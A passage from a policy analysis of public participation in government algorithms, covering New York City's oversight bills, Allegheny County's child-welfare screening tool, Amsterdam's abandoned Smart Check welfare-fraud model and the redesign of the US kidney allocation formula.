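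On 25 November 2025 the New York City Council unanimously passed three further bills, together called the GUARD Act. They were at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's own algorithms, according to City & State (2025). According to the council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025), one bill would create an independent office to audit agencies' tools and investigate complaints, another would require citywide standards for fairness testing, privacy and independent evaluation, and the third would make the new office publish a list of every system it has assessed before use.

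*NYC Council Introduction 199* (New York City Council, 2024) would also require the office to run a website where people could comment on a specific tool, an option the 2019 forums lacked. After the council passes a bill, the mayor can sign it, veto it or let it become law by doing nothing for 30 days, as de Blasio did in 2018.

Daniel Schwarz of the New York Civil Liberties Union, an advocate of regulation who had contributed to the shadow report, opposed the 2024 drafts of the bills because they lacked clear requirements and covered too little (citymeetings.nyc, *Testimony by Daniel Schwarz, Privacy and Technology Strategist*, 2024). A narrower measure, the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

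### The child-welfare score in Allegheny County

Allegheny County receives about 15,000 calls of concern about children each year, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Human Services Plan* (2025). Many concern a family's need, such as housing, rather than abuse. Staff must decide whether to "screen in" a call, which means sending someone to investigate, or to screen it out and perhaps offer help. The county investigates all allegations of physical and sexual abuse, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported, so the score matters for other allegations, such as neglect.

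The Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates the chance that the county will remove a child from home within two years of the call. It uses records from child welfare, jails, juvenile probation, mental health and addiction services, and births. According to the report of the Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms, the call screener and a supervisor can see the score and may disagree with it, but the highest scores require an investigation. Nobody who takes part in deciding on a removal, including investigators and judges, sees the score.

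This separation stops a high score from directly influencing the removal it predicts. The score still has an indirect influence, because it affects which families the county investigates, and a family has to come to the county's attention before the county can take a child away. The outcome variable is also still an official decision, as in the child-welfare models described earlier.

Before the tool was introduced, screeners searched the county's records by hand. The county found that they had screened out 27 per cent of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48 per cent of the lowest-risk ones. These figures strongly support giving screeners better information, provided one accepts the measure of risk behind them.

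### Meetings before the launch

The county asked for proposals in February 2014 and chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan, an economist at Auckland University of Technology. It then held six meetings about the project, the first three for important outside organisations and funders and the other three for the community. It invited more than 30 groups to the community meetings, including the courts and the ACLU. The county also commissioned an ethical review and published a reply to it.

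The Pittsburgh task force describes all this as an effort to involve people in the decision to use the tool. But according to the county's summary, the open meetings covered "the work to date, implementation timeline and results". The timeline suggests that the county was no longer considering whether to have a score. The summary mentions no feature of the tool that changed because of the meetings, so they are better evidence that the county was open about its work than that the public influenced it.

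### Workshops with affected families

For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues later held workshops with 83 people, including families with experience of the child welfare system, agency staff and service providers. Participants were uncomfortable with algorithmic decisions largely because they already distrusted the system that would use them. The researchers suggested that greater transparency and better communication could ease this discomfort. Vaithianathan was one of the researchers, so the study was not independent of the people who build such tools.

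In *Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare*, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) also asked whether agencies should use predictive models at all. They held seven workshops with 35 people who had been through the child welfare system or worked in it. Participants feared that the models would continue or worsen existing problems. They proposed using data to support families and suggested alternatives with little or no technology.

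Neither group was a random sample, so these workshops cannot show how common a view is. The two studies led to different kinds of recommendation partly because their questions differed. An agency can try to ease discomfort by explaining itself better, but a clearer explanation may only strengthen the objections of families who oppose the prediction itself.

### The Pittsburgh task force

The University of Pittsburgh's Institute for Cyber Law, Policy, and Security (Pitt Cyber) set up the Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms in 2020 with money from two local foundations. The task force's report lists 21 members, mostly academics, with some from foundations and community organisations. They included Alexandra Chouldechova, whose formula relates error rates to base rates, and Nyssa Taylor of the ACLU, who had opposed Pennsylvania's sentencing tool.

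Seven city and county officials formed a separate advisory panel and did not sign the report. One of them, Erin Dalton, became director of the department that runs the child-welfare score. The task force was therefore more independent of government than New York's, but it had no legal standing. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2020) reported that the task force's founder, David Hickton, said at the start that its suggestions would not bind local governments.

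The organisers planned four community meetings for spring 2020 and held two, both in the Pittsburgh neighbourhood of Homewood, before the pandemic closed public spaces. They invited more than 100 leaders of organisations to the first and advertised the second on social media. In total, 47 people came. Just over 100 people joined an online university workshop, and ten attended a neighbourhood group's virtual meeting while about 20 watched. An episode of a weekly Facebook programme for Black residents had more than 18,000 views, though watching a broadcast is not the same as taking part in a discussion.

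The organisers first explained what an algorithm is and then asked about tools that the police, the courts and the county were using. This produced much more specific comments than New York's forums could. Participants said the courts' pretrial risk assessment reduced the power of police and prosecutors over bail, but that some of its questions discriminated by age, address and employment. They also objected that it ignored why someone had missed a court date. One resident said that a system predicting something negative from history would produce "more negativity".

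Many residents wanted the government to use algorithms to find out where people needed services, but objected to using them for punishment. They thought the government should not use predictive policing. They also wanted the county to explain what problem its child-welfare score solved, even though it had held open meetings about the score several years earlier.

### Recommendations and replies

The task force published seven recommendations in March 2022:

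- Match the amount of public participation to the risk that a system poses.
- Involve the public from the first plans until any later changes.
- Get outside reviews of higher-risk systems.
- Check government purchases for hidden algorithms.
- List systems on a public website.
- Avoid facial recognition.
- Evaluate the recommendations after a year.

The second recommendation closely follows residents' request that officials approach them when a problem arose, before anyone had chosen an algorithm to solve it. The task force did not examine any tool's accuracy, so when it praised the county as a model of openness, it was praising how the county developed the child-welfare score and published reviews of it.

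The task force objected most to a police system that predicted crime hot spots. Researchers reported that serious violent crime had fallen by 25.3 per cent in the targeted areas compared with similar areas. Some members found this convincing and others distrusted the data, but all agreed that the secrecy around the project justified its suspension. In June 2020 Mayor Bill Peduto thanked the task force for its warning and said the city had suspended the programme indefinitely, according to the local news site PublicSource. Funding for the city's partnership with the researchers had already ended in 2019, so the task force may have helped to keep the programme closed rather than caused it to close.

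The county welcomed the report on the day it appeared, without committing to anything new. In WESA's *Pitt task force calls for transparency, public input* (2022), a spokesperson said that Dalton was pleased with the emphasis on community engagement and that the department already had a record of developing its tools in public.

The city later told PublicSource that it had found the recommendations helpful. Under its internal policy, the city asks vendors how their algorithms work, which resembles the recommendation on purchases. But it did not publish the policy and declined to give PublicSource a copy. The county was still writing its own rules, starting with generative AI, and had not decided whether to make them public. Beth Schwanke, Pitt Cyber's executive director, urged both governments to be more open.

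### A survey of public awareness

*The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (Lin, Schwanke and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that three task force members helped run in April and May 2021. The team emailed 7,982 residents on a university's register of research volunteers, and 1,566 completed the questionnaire. The team weighted the answers to match the county's population by age, gender, ethnicity, education and income, but this cannot correct for an unusual interest in research.

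Only 8 per cent of respondents said they knew of an algorithm that the city or county used in public decisions, close to the 9 per cent in the RSA's British survey who knew that the criminal justice system used automated decisions. Another 25 per cent were unsure. When shown a list of tools, 52 per cent recognised smart traffic lights and 29 per cent recognised predictive policing. Far fewer recognised any of the others, including the child-welfare score, and about a third had heard of none of them. The 8 per cent figure reflects only what people could recall unprompted, so it understates how many had some idea that these systems existed.

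The most common concern, shared by 73 per cent of respondents, was that little is known about how the algorithms work. Lack of public involvement and third-party access to the data each worried 65 per cent. While 71 per cent approved of algorithms in transport, only 37 per cent approved of them in criminal justice, and 37 per cent in social services. Between 17 and 21 per cent of respondents in non-white groups strongly opposed the use of algorithms in criminal justice, compared with 7 per cent of white respondents.

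People are unlikely to attend a meeting about a tool they have never heard of, so open meetings tend to draw those who already know about it. In this survey, people who had dealt with a local government service were 2.8 times as likely to know of an algorithm. Open meetings may therefore bring in more affected people than a lottery would. But if nobody attends, officials can conclude almost nothing about whether residents accept the tool, because residents may not know it exists.

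Visiting existing groups, as the Pittsburgh organisers did, solves part of this problem. The county could also use its records to write to families it has scored and invite them to discuss the score, but some may not know that anyone reported them and would find out from the letter.

### The score's present status

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services still describes the score as in use since 2016, on a website that also carries its plans for 2026–27. It cites research that found the tool reduced the gap in investigation rates between Black and white families, for the highest-risk calls, from 10.6 to 1.8 per cent. Among the families investigated, the gap in removals fell from 4.3 to 1.2 per cent. The county had no structured risk assessment before the tool, so the comparison is with screeners using records and their own judgement, not with a simpler checklist or the help that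 families in the workshops preferred.

According to Pitt Magazine, the federal Justice Department has raised a different concern, that the score may flag families with disabilities, and the county has promised to respond. The tool's inputs include records of mental health treatment, so a parent's use of public services can affect the prediction. Removing those records might make the tool less accurate, but keeping them might discourage parents from seeking treatment, which no measure of the tool's accuracy would show.

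## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model and its council of benefit recipients

Amsterdam already had a standing body for people on benefits, the Participation Council, when it developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. In Allegheny County, by contrast, officials and researchers had to find families willing to discuss the child-welfare score. In March 2022 the Participation Council told Amsterdam to stop the project. The city dropped some of the inputs the council had criticised and continued. It ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023 and abandoned it that November because the city could not rule out discrimination.

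### Earlier Dutch scandals

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the public learned that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The scandal pushed some families into poverty, and the government resigned over it in 2021. These figures come from the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports. Amnesty International (2023) considers the tax authority's discriminatory algorithm one of the causes of the scandal.

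In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, another national system for detecting welfare fraud, on grounds of privacy rather than bias. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that the court found the law behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between privacy and the interest in catching fraud.

Rotterdam gave up its fraud model in 2023, after Lighthouse Reports found it biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that Rotterdam could have found such biases before using the model by examining its categories. Amsterdam had also used an older "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

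### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Payments can be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

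The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first check and refer fewer people to investigators, with a larger share of those referrals turning up errors. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping vulnerable people out of debt, because recipients must repay anything they were not entitled to. A city document projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

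Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so staff can see what raised a person's score. Its 15 inputs included earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The final version left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes. The model labelled any application scoring above 0.56 "investigation-worthy", according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

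The model was also trained to predict that label, which the developers took from 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that staff could interpret the label subjectively. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam pointed out that if staff had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to repeat them.

As safeguards, the city assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights and planned training to stop staff from trusting the score too much. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee would review the label, a second would investigate and a third would decide on the benefit. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

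For its measure of fairness, the city chose the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. It wanted this share to be the same for every group, so that each would carry an equal part of the burden. The false positive rate, by contrast, counts only applicants with nothing to investigate. The first version of the model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of Dutch applicants. The false positive rates were further apart, at 43.9 and 25.9 per cent. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.7 per cent and nothing else had changed, the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would still have been about 34 per cent.

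### The Participation Council's advice

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, who were benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. It could advise the city on welfare and work, whether or not the city asked. One member, Anke van der Vliet, had helped found a group for women on welfare in the late 1970s.

City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, they explained the model's purpose, data and inputs, an analysis of its bias, and how it would change their work. Members asked questions and then deliberated. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" van der Vliet recalled. The members were still not persuaded after two more meetings.

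In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It gave three main reasons:

- The model treated personal traits such as year of birth as signs of possible fraud, which the council considered discriminatory.
- Only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so it was disproportionate to process everyone's personal data in this way.
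- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

In response, the developers removed age and other inputs that could introduce bias, used fewer inputs overall and took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly. But they continued the project, and the council took no further part in it.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later said there was "too much emotion" in the council for it to ever support Smart Check. But he joined the team only after the council had given its advice, and the letter's point about the 3 per cent was an argument about costs and benefits. He may still have been right that no version of the model would have won the council over, because two of the council's three objections did not depend on how the model was built.

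### Why less bias could not answer the council

A model can treat groups equally and still place a heavy burden on honest people. Suppose 1,000 people apply for welfare and 30 of them commit fraud, in line with the council's figure. A model that wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest applicants in every group has equal false positive rates, yet it sends 97 honest people to investigators. Correcting bias can change which groups those 97 people come from, but it cannot justify the city's decision to score all 1,000 applicants as possible suspects to find 30.

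The council objected to the use of age partly on statistical grounds, but it also thought it wrong to hold a person's year of birth against them, even if age predicted fraud accurately. Removing age answered that complaint, but the model still used the remaining inputs to compare each applicant with people the city had investigated. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, doubted that officials could legitimately judge people's future behaviour from such data.

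The city's later correction for nationality bias also required more personal data, because the developers needed to know the nationality of the people in the training data. The council considered the data processing disproportionate, so it had little reason to welcome this.

The city had a serious reply to the proportionality objection. Its caseworkers already checked every application for signs of a problem, and many of the people they sent to investigators had done nothing wrong. A more accurate model would send fewer such people to investigators. The 3 per cent figure also covered only fraud, while the city was looking for honest mistakes as well, which could also leave people in debt. But the reply depended on Smart Check being more accurate than the caseworkers, which the city had not shown when the council wrote its letter.

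It also left out what happens after a mistake. Henk Kroon, who helps benefit recipients at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls". People may find it easier to challenge a caseworker's misreading of a form than a model's score, even if the caseworker makes more mistakes than the model.

### Tests and the live pilot

In May 2022, two months after the council's letter, the city tested the first model on recent applications. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was biased against migrants and men. The city found the opposite pattern in its caseworkers' decisions.

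The developers then reweighted the training data. Among people whose applications had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. They did the reverse among people whose applications had not deserved investigation. This removed most of the gap by nationality. The city did not try to correct any other bias, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often a flag was wrong also grew, which shows that reducing one measure of unfairness can increase another.

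| Who decided | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, 2022 | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western almost twice as often as Western | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, 2023 pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Internal tests suggested that the reweighted model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers, and the city went ahead with a live pilot. Members of the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker of the Green Party, said they were "being informed", not asked to vote.

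The pilot ran from April to August 2023 according to the city's research platform, April to July according to the Algorithm Register, and June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely more likely than caseworkers to find applications that deserved investigation. The city, however, reported that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

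Lighthouse Reports has the stronger evidence on the model's performance because it published the counts behind its analysis. City staff ran Lighthouse's tests on the real data and returned only totals, since privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. The comparison with caseworkers is less certain. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports' methodology, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' check. If so, the model could only be compared with caseworkers' results from an earlier period.

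A cut point set too low probably explains many of the extra flags. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks that a higher cut point could easily have fixed this, but that the low one would not explain why the bias changed direction.

Some of that change may have been due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the men, a gap of 22 per cent would mean it wrongly flagged about 146 women and 120 men. A fair model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in thirteen. On those assumptions, it would be reasonable for the city to call the result inconclusive and for Lighthouse Reports to report that the model had wrongly flagged more women.

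The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The first figure is rough because existing teams did most of the work.

### What ended the project

In early November 2023 de Zwart recommended that the city stop. He argued that the model risked automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it was necessary or useful enough to justify this risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the member of the city's executive responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to end the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. De Koning and others on the team had wanted to test the model for about another year. The city council endorsed the decision on 17 April 2024.

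The timing suggests that the pilot data mattered far more than the Participation Council's advice. The city continued with the model for 20 months after receiving the council's letter and stopped within a few months of the pilot. If the results had been good, the city would probably have kept the model, even though the council's objections to scoring every applicant would have been just as strong.

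The test was inconclusive, but it ended the project because Groot Wassink required near certainty that the model did not discriminate, a standard the city did not apply to its caseworkers. The earlier scandals help to explain why he required it. He later said he would have found it "very difficult to justify" a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also mentions growing political pressure. The Participation Council may have contributed to that pressure, but neither the journalists nor the city reports that Groot Wassink cited its advice.

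The city says that citizen participation played "a crucial role" in developing the model and that the elected council's concerns reflected those of the Participation Council. The first claim is fair with respect to the model's inputs. The second shows that the two bodies agreed, but not that one influenced the other. Officials accepted advice on how to build the tool but could still reject advice not to use it, as with the police panels in England.

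If the city had followed the advice in March 2022, it would have saved some of the money and nearly 1,600 applicants would not have been scored. But it might not have had evidence that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often. Van der Vliet was not surprised by that finding and said, "But we have always said that." Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, regretted that the city had gone back to a biased process. The Participation Council was small and could not prove what Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients thought, and some of them might have preferred a well-tested model to the caseworkers.

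### What Amsterdam has done since

On 12 December 2023, within weeks of the decision to end the pilot, the city's executive proposed abolishing the Participation Council. The city council agreed on 24 January 2024. In the decision, the city government said an evaluation had found that the participation system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not link the abolition to Smart Check. The city planned to consult organisations representing benefit recipients instead for about a year. The Participation Council no longer existed when the city council voted in April to end the project for good.

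A January 2025 ordinance, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam*, created a successor council with 6 to 12 members. The executive appoints the members and an independent chair. The executive must expressly weigh any advice that arrives on time, but can still reject it. The new council has six weeks to answer a request for advice and can extend this once by up to four weeks. The old council sent its letter on Smart Check about six months after the first presentation.

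Former members of the Participation Council cannot join the new council. The official explanation is that other people should get a turn, but the rule also excludes everyone who had learned how to question Smart Check. City staff support the new council, including by writing up its advice according to its wishes. This makes membership easier for people without experience of official documents, but also makes the council more dependent on the administration it advises.

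At first, only benefit recipients and representatives of their organisations could join the council. In October 2025 the city also admitted former recipients, professionals and others with relevant knowledge, and set a target of at least six seats for current recipients or their organisations, according to Gemeente Amsterdam (2025). On a full council of twelve, half the members could now come from outside those two groups.

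The city presents the consultation on Smart Check as an example to its own staff. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" and notes that the project later ended, but doesn't mention that the council had asked for it to end. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but its entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the pre-pilot claim that the model assesses applications better than staff do.

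Bodaar said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June it had postponed it several times.

De Zwart had asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Amsterdam took a small step in that direction in July 2025, when, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* entry, it began using an algorithm to identify which requests for local tax relief qualify. The tool covers only people who have already applied, and an employee makes the final decision.

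## The American formula for allocating donated kidneys

In Amsterdam, benefit recipients could change a model's inputs but could not stop the city from using it. American kidney patients had more influence over the formula that sets the order in which they are offered donated kidneys. Between 2003 and 2014, a national network rewrote this formula, using public meetings, written comments and published simulations. It first planned to give each kidney to whoever would gain the most years of life from it. Patients and surgeons objected, and the network eventually dropped the plan.

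The formula allocates a scarce public good and, like a recidivism score, relies on a prediction about each person. The fullest account is David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022). Robinson had worked with civil rights groups on software used in courts and was looking for a case in which the public had helped design an important algorithm. He says he fundamentally admires the result, so the network's records are a useful check on his account.

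### A list based on waiting

In 1984 Congress called for a national computer system to match donated organs with patients. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules, and the non-profit United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) ran the system under a federal contract. A separate body, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), analyses the results and simulates proposed changes. In a talk for the research institute Data & Society, Robinson and Rosenblat point out that patients, donors and their relatives must hold at least a quarter of the seats on the board that approves the formula.

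Early versions gave priority to patients whose immune systems closely matched the donor's. This tended to favour patients of the same race as the donor, which put Black patients at a disadvantage. Better drugs made close matching less important, and waiting time became the main factor as the network gave matching less weight.

Allocating kidneys by waiting time is easy to understand, but OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) argues that it ignores how long each patient can survive the wait. It also produced poor matches. A 75-year-old could receive a 28-year-old's kidney and die when it could still have worked for many years. A young patient could receive an old kidney that soon failed, and then need another.

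### Years of life and the Dallas forum

The network's board ordered a review in 2003 and a year later asked its kidney committee to consider how much longer each patient would live with a transplant. The resulting measure, life years from transplant (LYFT), is a patient's expected survival with a transplant minus that on dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood. Someone who would live 25 years with a transplant and 10 on dialysis would gain 15 years.

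On 8 February 2007, hundreds of surgeons, nurses, social workers, patients and living donors met at an airport hotel in Dallas to discuss the plan. According to the Sun Journal (2007), the network projected that it would add 11,457 years of life. An SRTR chart showed that the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would rise from 7 to 23 per cent, and the share going to people in their fifties would fall by about half.

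After lunch, Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer, was the first speaker without a medical degree or a doctorate. He had an inherited disease that slowly destroys the kidneys. He ran marathons and had looked after himself for decades, and he argued that the plan would punish him for not needing a kidney when he was younger. His daughters had inherited the disease and would face the same penalty.

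Others made similar objections to the press. Norma Knowles, a 38-year-old social worker waiting for a second transplant, asked who could say that an older person's five years mattered less than a younger person's nine. J. Richard Thistlethwaite, a transplant surgeon, wanted much more public debate. Mark Stegall, the surgeon who led the group behind the plan, replied that once people had seen the projected gain, it was hard to say they should not try to achieve it.

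In the Data & Society talk, Robinson says the network abandoned the pure version of the plan after this meeting, but the network's records show a more gradual change. In September 2008 it asked for comments on a score that combined LYFT with time on dialysis and the quality of the kidney, and it held a second forum in St Louis in January 2009. The American Society of Transplant Surgeons also had doubts about LYFT, as Freeman, Matas and colleagues explain in *Moving kidney allocation forward*.

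Robinson says the plan failed largely because people thought it unfair. In its 2012 proposal, the network said the plan was too complex. A patient's rank could change greatly from one kidney to the next, so hospitals would not know whose medical tests to keep up to date. Both reasons probably mattered, but complexity cannot explain why the later plans gave older patients so many more kidneys, because a very simple rule, such as serving the youngest first, would have favoured the young even more.

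### Matching by age

Participants in St Louis suggested matching patients and donors by age as a simpler approach. After the forum, the kidney committee chose six alternatives for SRTR to simulate. SRTR reported the results in *Final Analyses for the OPTN Kidney Committee* (2010).

Under the plan that the network published in February 2011, the 20 per cent of kidneys likely to last longest would go to the patients likely to live longest. For the other 80 per cent, patients within 15 years of the donor's age would come first. The committee estimated that over 1,100 kidneys would go to people aged 50 and younger instead of older patients. Lainie Friedman Ross, a medical ethicist, told American Medical News (2011) that this was discrimination.

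Commenters generally accepted the second part but worried about age matching, according to OPTN's *Kidney Committee Update*. That August the committee heard that age matching might violate the federal Age Discrimination Act. John Friedewald, who chaired the committee, told KFF Health News that the objection came from the Department of Justice and that "we dropped it".

The committee ran more than 50 simulations in all. Friedewald (2013), in *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System*, showed the board how the main options compared:

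| Option | Years of life gained | Share of kidneys to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing of kidneys | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching plus longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching for a fifth of kidneys | 8,380 | 52% |

The board adopted the last option in June 2013. Its projected gain was about 17,400 years of life smaller than LYFT's, a reduction of about two-thirds, but older patients kept a much larger share of the kidneys. The table gave everyone in the debate the same estimate of the years of life given up, though it cannot show whether the trade-off was a good one.

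### The rule in force since 2014

The new formula took effect on 4 December 2014. It scores each kidney using ten facts about the donor, such as age, height, diabetes and cause of death. A lower score means a lower estimated risk of failure. A kidney that scores 10 per cent has a higher estimated risk than only 10 per cent of recent donors' kidneys.

It also scores each adult patient's estimated survival after a transplant. For someone without diabetes, the score is:

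0.047 × (years of age above 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1) + 0.398 if they have had a transplant + 0.130 if they are not yet on dialysis

Diabetes adds 1.262 to a patient's score and lowers the other terms in the formula. A low score means a long expected life, and the fifth of adults with the lowest scores get priority for the best fifth of kidneys. Patients whose immune systems would reject almost any kidney still come first, as do children and people who once donated an organ.

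Predicted survival has no effect on who gets the remaining kidneys. Patients receive one point for each year of waiting, plus points for being hard to match. Waiting time now runs from the first day of dialysis, even if the patient joined the list years later.

The lawyers had objected to age as a fixed boundary, but age still counts towards the survival score. In the network's 2013 data, 97 per cent of candidates aged 18 to 25 were in the favoured fifth, compared with 10 per cent of those aged 46 to 55 and nobody over 55. The rule therefore comes close to an age limit for the best kidneys, although a healthy 50-year-old can still qualify.

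The score is also a modest predictor of survival. When two recipients live for different lengths of time, it correctly predicts which one lives longer in about 69 per cent of cases. A model using every available measure reached only about 71 per cent. The committee thought the score was accurate enough to sort patients into two broad groups, but not to rank them individually.

### Two patients and three kidneys

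Suppose two patients have the same blood type and live in the same area. Neither has diabetes or has had a transplant, and nobody with special priority is ahead of them. The younger is 30, and started dialysis and joined the waiting list three years ago. The older is 60, started dialysis six years ago and joined the list four years ago. A transplant would add 15 years to the younger patient's life and 5 to the older patient's.

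Their survival scores are 0.047 × 5 + 0.315 × ln 4, or about 0.67, and 0.047 × 35 + 0.315 × ln 7, or about 2.26. In 2013 the line for the favoured fifth was a little above 1.3, so only the younger patient qualifies. The table shows who would receive the first offer of each kidney if both were still waiting:

| Kidney | Old rule | LYFT | 2011 plan | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor aged 25, index 10% | Older | Younger | Younger | Younger |
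| Donor aged 35, index 40% | Older | Younger | Younger | Older |
| Donor aged 58, index 60% | Older | Younger | Older | Older |

The old rule ranks the two patients by their time on the list, which is four years for one and three for the other. LYFT ranks them by the years of life they would gain, 15 against 5, whichever kidney arrives. Under the 2011 plan, the second kidney goes to the younger patient because the donor was 35. Under the final rule, that kidney is outside the best fifth, so it goes to the older patient, who has been on dialysis for six years rather than three.

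If the older patient had joined the list only two years ago, the old rule would have put the younger patient first for all three kidneys. The results under the final rule would stay the same. The change mainly helps people who had poor medical care and joined the list late. Robinson reports that the gap in transplant rates between racial groups narrowed greatly after 2014.

### What the public changed

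Patients had the most influence early on, over the formula's basic aim. Their objections helped to defeat LYFT, though surgeons and hospitals also opposed it. The St Louis participants who suggested age matching included three patient organisations as well as professional societies, but federal lawyers then ruled it out. The committee itself decided to limit survival matching to a fifth of kidneys, after its simulations showed that this would not greatly reduce any group's access.

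The last round of written comments, in late 2012, changed much less. Sixteen comments on the survival score questioned its accuracy, its stability and its use of age, but the committee kept it unchanged. Eight opposed counting time on dialysis before a patient joined the list. The committee kept that rule too, because removing or capping this time would have disproportionately harmed minority patients. It accepted some technical requests, for example by dropping a fixed limit on antibody levels for certain transplants between blood types.

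A court case did more than ten years of discussion to change how geography affected allocation. The network first offered most kidneys within fixed local zones, and in 2007 patients waited eight to ten years in New York City but about two in Albany. The 2012 proposal listed unequal access by location among the old system's faults but left the zones in place. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued because a lung donated in nearby New Jersey could go to a less ill patient there. Within days the network had to drop the zones for lungs. It dropped them for kidneys in March 2021, and hospitals within 250 nautical miles of the donor now get the first offers, according to Baylor Scott & White Health's *Kidney Transplant Updates* (2021).

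### Robinson's assessment

Robinson concluded that the debate itself had changed what people thought was fair, though he began his research thinking of public opinion as something officials could collect. Years of argument did not bring people to consensus, but left most of them willing to accept a compromise. He also credits SRTR's charts and plain summaries, without which each patient group would have needed its own statisticians.

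He is more critical of how people came to take part. The meetings were open, but attending could mean flying across the country, and the organisers did not seek out participants systematically. Grawe heard about Dallas through a patients' group. Another activist became involved because his own kidney doctor sat on the policy committee. In a panel transcript that Hendrix (2023) published as *Voices in the Code*, Robinson said he would not hold up this outreach as a model.

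The process was also slow. If the network's projection was right, patients lost about 8,380 years of life for each year without the new rule. Some of the delay improved the rule, since the simulations and legal advice exposed real problems, but this didn't help patients who died on the list in the meantime.

At the same panel, Robinson described a leaked email in which the head of UNOS compared public participation to putting a toddler's drawing on the wall, which implies that participation is only for show. Robinson answered that in this case the experts wanted one thing and got something very different, and that some are still angry about it. This is good evidence that the consultation was genuine, although the experts were divided.

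### Race adjustments

The redesign did not address the estimate of kidney function, which also affected who could join the list. Adults not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time once their estimate falls to 20 or below, on a scale where lower is worse. Laboratories commonly used an equation that gave a Black patient a higher estimate than a white patient with the same test result, so Black patients reached the threshold later.

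*How an Algorithm Blocked Kidney Transplants to Black Patients* describes a study of 57,000 people with kidney disease in one Massachusetts hospital system. Without the adjustment for race, a third of the Black patients would have moved into a more severe category, and 64 would have qualified for the transplant list, though doctors had referred none of them.

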